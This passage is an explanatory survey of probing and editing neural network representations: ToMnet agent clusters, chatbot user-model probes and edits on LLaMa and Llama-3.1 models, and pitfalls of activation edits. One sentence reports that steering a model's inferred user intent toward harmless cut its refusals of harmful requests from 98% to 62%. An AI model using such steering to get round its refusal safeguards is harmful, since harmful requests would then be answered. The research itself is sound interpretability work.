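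The agents with sight but no memory also formed two unexpected clusters in the plot. To find out what the clusters meant, the researchers gave ToMnet the centre of each one and compared its predictions. For one centre, it predicted that the agent would explore clockwise, and for the other, anti-clockwise. The agents had learned to follow the walls on one side or the other.

The published losses don't include separate figures for the version with the bottleneck, so readers can't tell from them whether clearer structure came with better predictions. The researchers plotted the new embeddings directly, without t-SNE, and t-SNE might have revealed groups in the old embeddings. The shuffle mixed agents of different types and preferences, so the higher loss could come entirely from those group traits. Shuffling embeddings only among agents of the same type with the same preferred object would test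 for individual features.

### Editing a chatbot's model of its user

Researchers have also edited what a chatbot infers about the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model. They used language models to generate thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to read these traits from LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations.

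The researchers made two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the activation at the end of an added sentence that began to state the user's trait. Control probes (unrelated to control tasks) used the activation at the end of the user's own last message. To edit a trait, the researchers added a probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while the chatbot answered 30 questions. For each question, GPT-4 was given the answers for two contrasting users, such as an older adult and an adolescent, and judged which answer matched which user, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

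| Trait | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: successful edits | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The probes that read each trait best were less effective than the others for editing it. Before one edit, the chatbot answered a question about travel to Hawaii by suggesting both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

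In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a vector of 128 numbers that was meant to be both read and edited. They had a frozen language model read a conversation and then answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained the vector so that a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation would give the same answers. The vector therefore represents what the model infers about the user, whether or not the inferences are true.

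On Llama-3.1-8B, editing the vector changed 78% of the model's answers to the intended ones, compared with 21% for a similar edit of the full activation and 13% for a random edit. Part of this advantage arises because the researchers measured success with the same kind of questions they had used in training. In a more independent test, changing the user's inferred intent from hostile to harmless reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Changing the inferred gender had about the same effect as a random edit.

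Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial, explicit statements about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but at most 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the invented conversations used for the 2024 dashboard may also do worse on natural ones.

An edit can also fail where a probe succeeds. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which a character might be mistaken about something. Probes on some parts of the model could read the character's belief with more than 80% accuracy. Before any edit, the model answered 33% of the questions about mistaken beliefs correctly. Adding the direction from the probe for the character's belief left accuracy at 30%, no better than adding a random direction. Adding a direction for false statements that the character believed raised it to 66%, but accuracy on stories without a mistaken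 belief fell from 95% to 85%.

All these edits concern traits or beliefs that many people can share. Two users of the same age, gender, education and status would look the same on the 2024 dashboard. To show that a chatbot uses features of an individual, researchers would have to swap the representations of two such users and find that the replies still changed as expected from each user's history.

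### What can go wrong with an edit

An edit can push an activation outside the range that the network normally encounters. If a researcher triples a customer's component, the result may lie far from the activation of any real visit, and a change in the output may be a malfunction. Researchers can check for this by comparing the edited activation's distance from its nearest real neighbours with the usual distance between real activations. Copying a whole activation from another real visit partly avoids this problem, but the copied activation may still conflict with what the rest of the network is processing.

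Random edits of the same size help show how fragile a network is. In Holmov and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, random edits changed 27% of the answers to the intended ones, about half the rate for the trained vector. But a random direction is a lenient control if such directions mostly have little effect on the network. The difference between two visits by the same customer is a stricter control, because the network normally processes that kind of variation.

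Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. When Holmov and colleagues edited one trait in Llama, 37% of the answers about other traits changed. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested language models that play a user with an assigned profile. Steering the models' activations more strongly generally made their messages reflect that profile less.

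If removing the component has no effect, the network may contain another copy of the same information, or it may be able to identify the customer again from later clicks. The researcher would then need to edit several layers or repeat the edit after every click. If adding a component changes the output, this shows only that the network can respond to it, so removal and addition are more convincing together.

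Finally, editing a component doesn't remove a confound from it. If a customer always uses the same phone, $a_p$ includes the phone's effect, so swapping $a_p$ could change the predictions even if the network had learned nothing else about the customer. Swapping components between customers who use the same kind of phone would rule this out.
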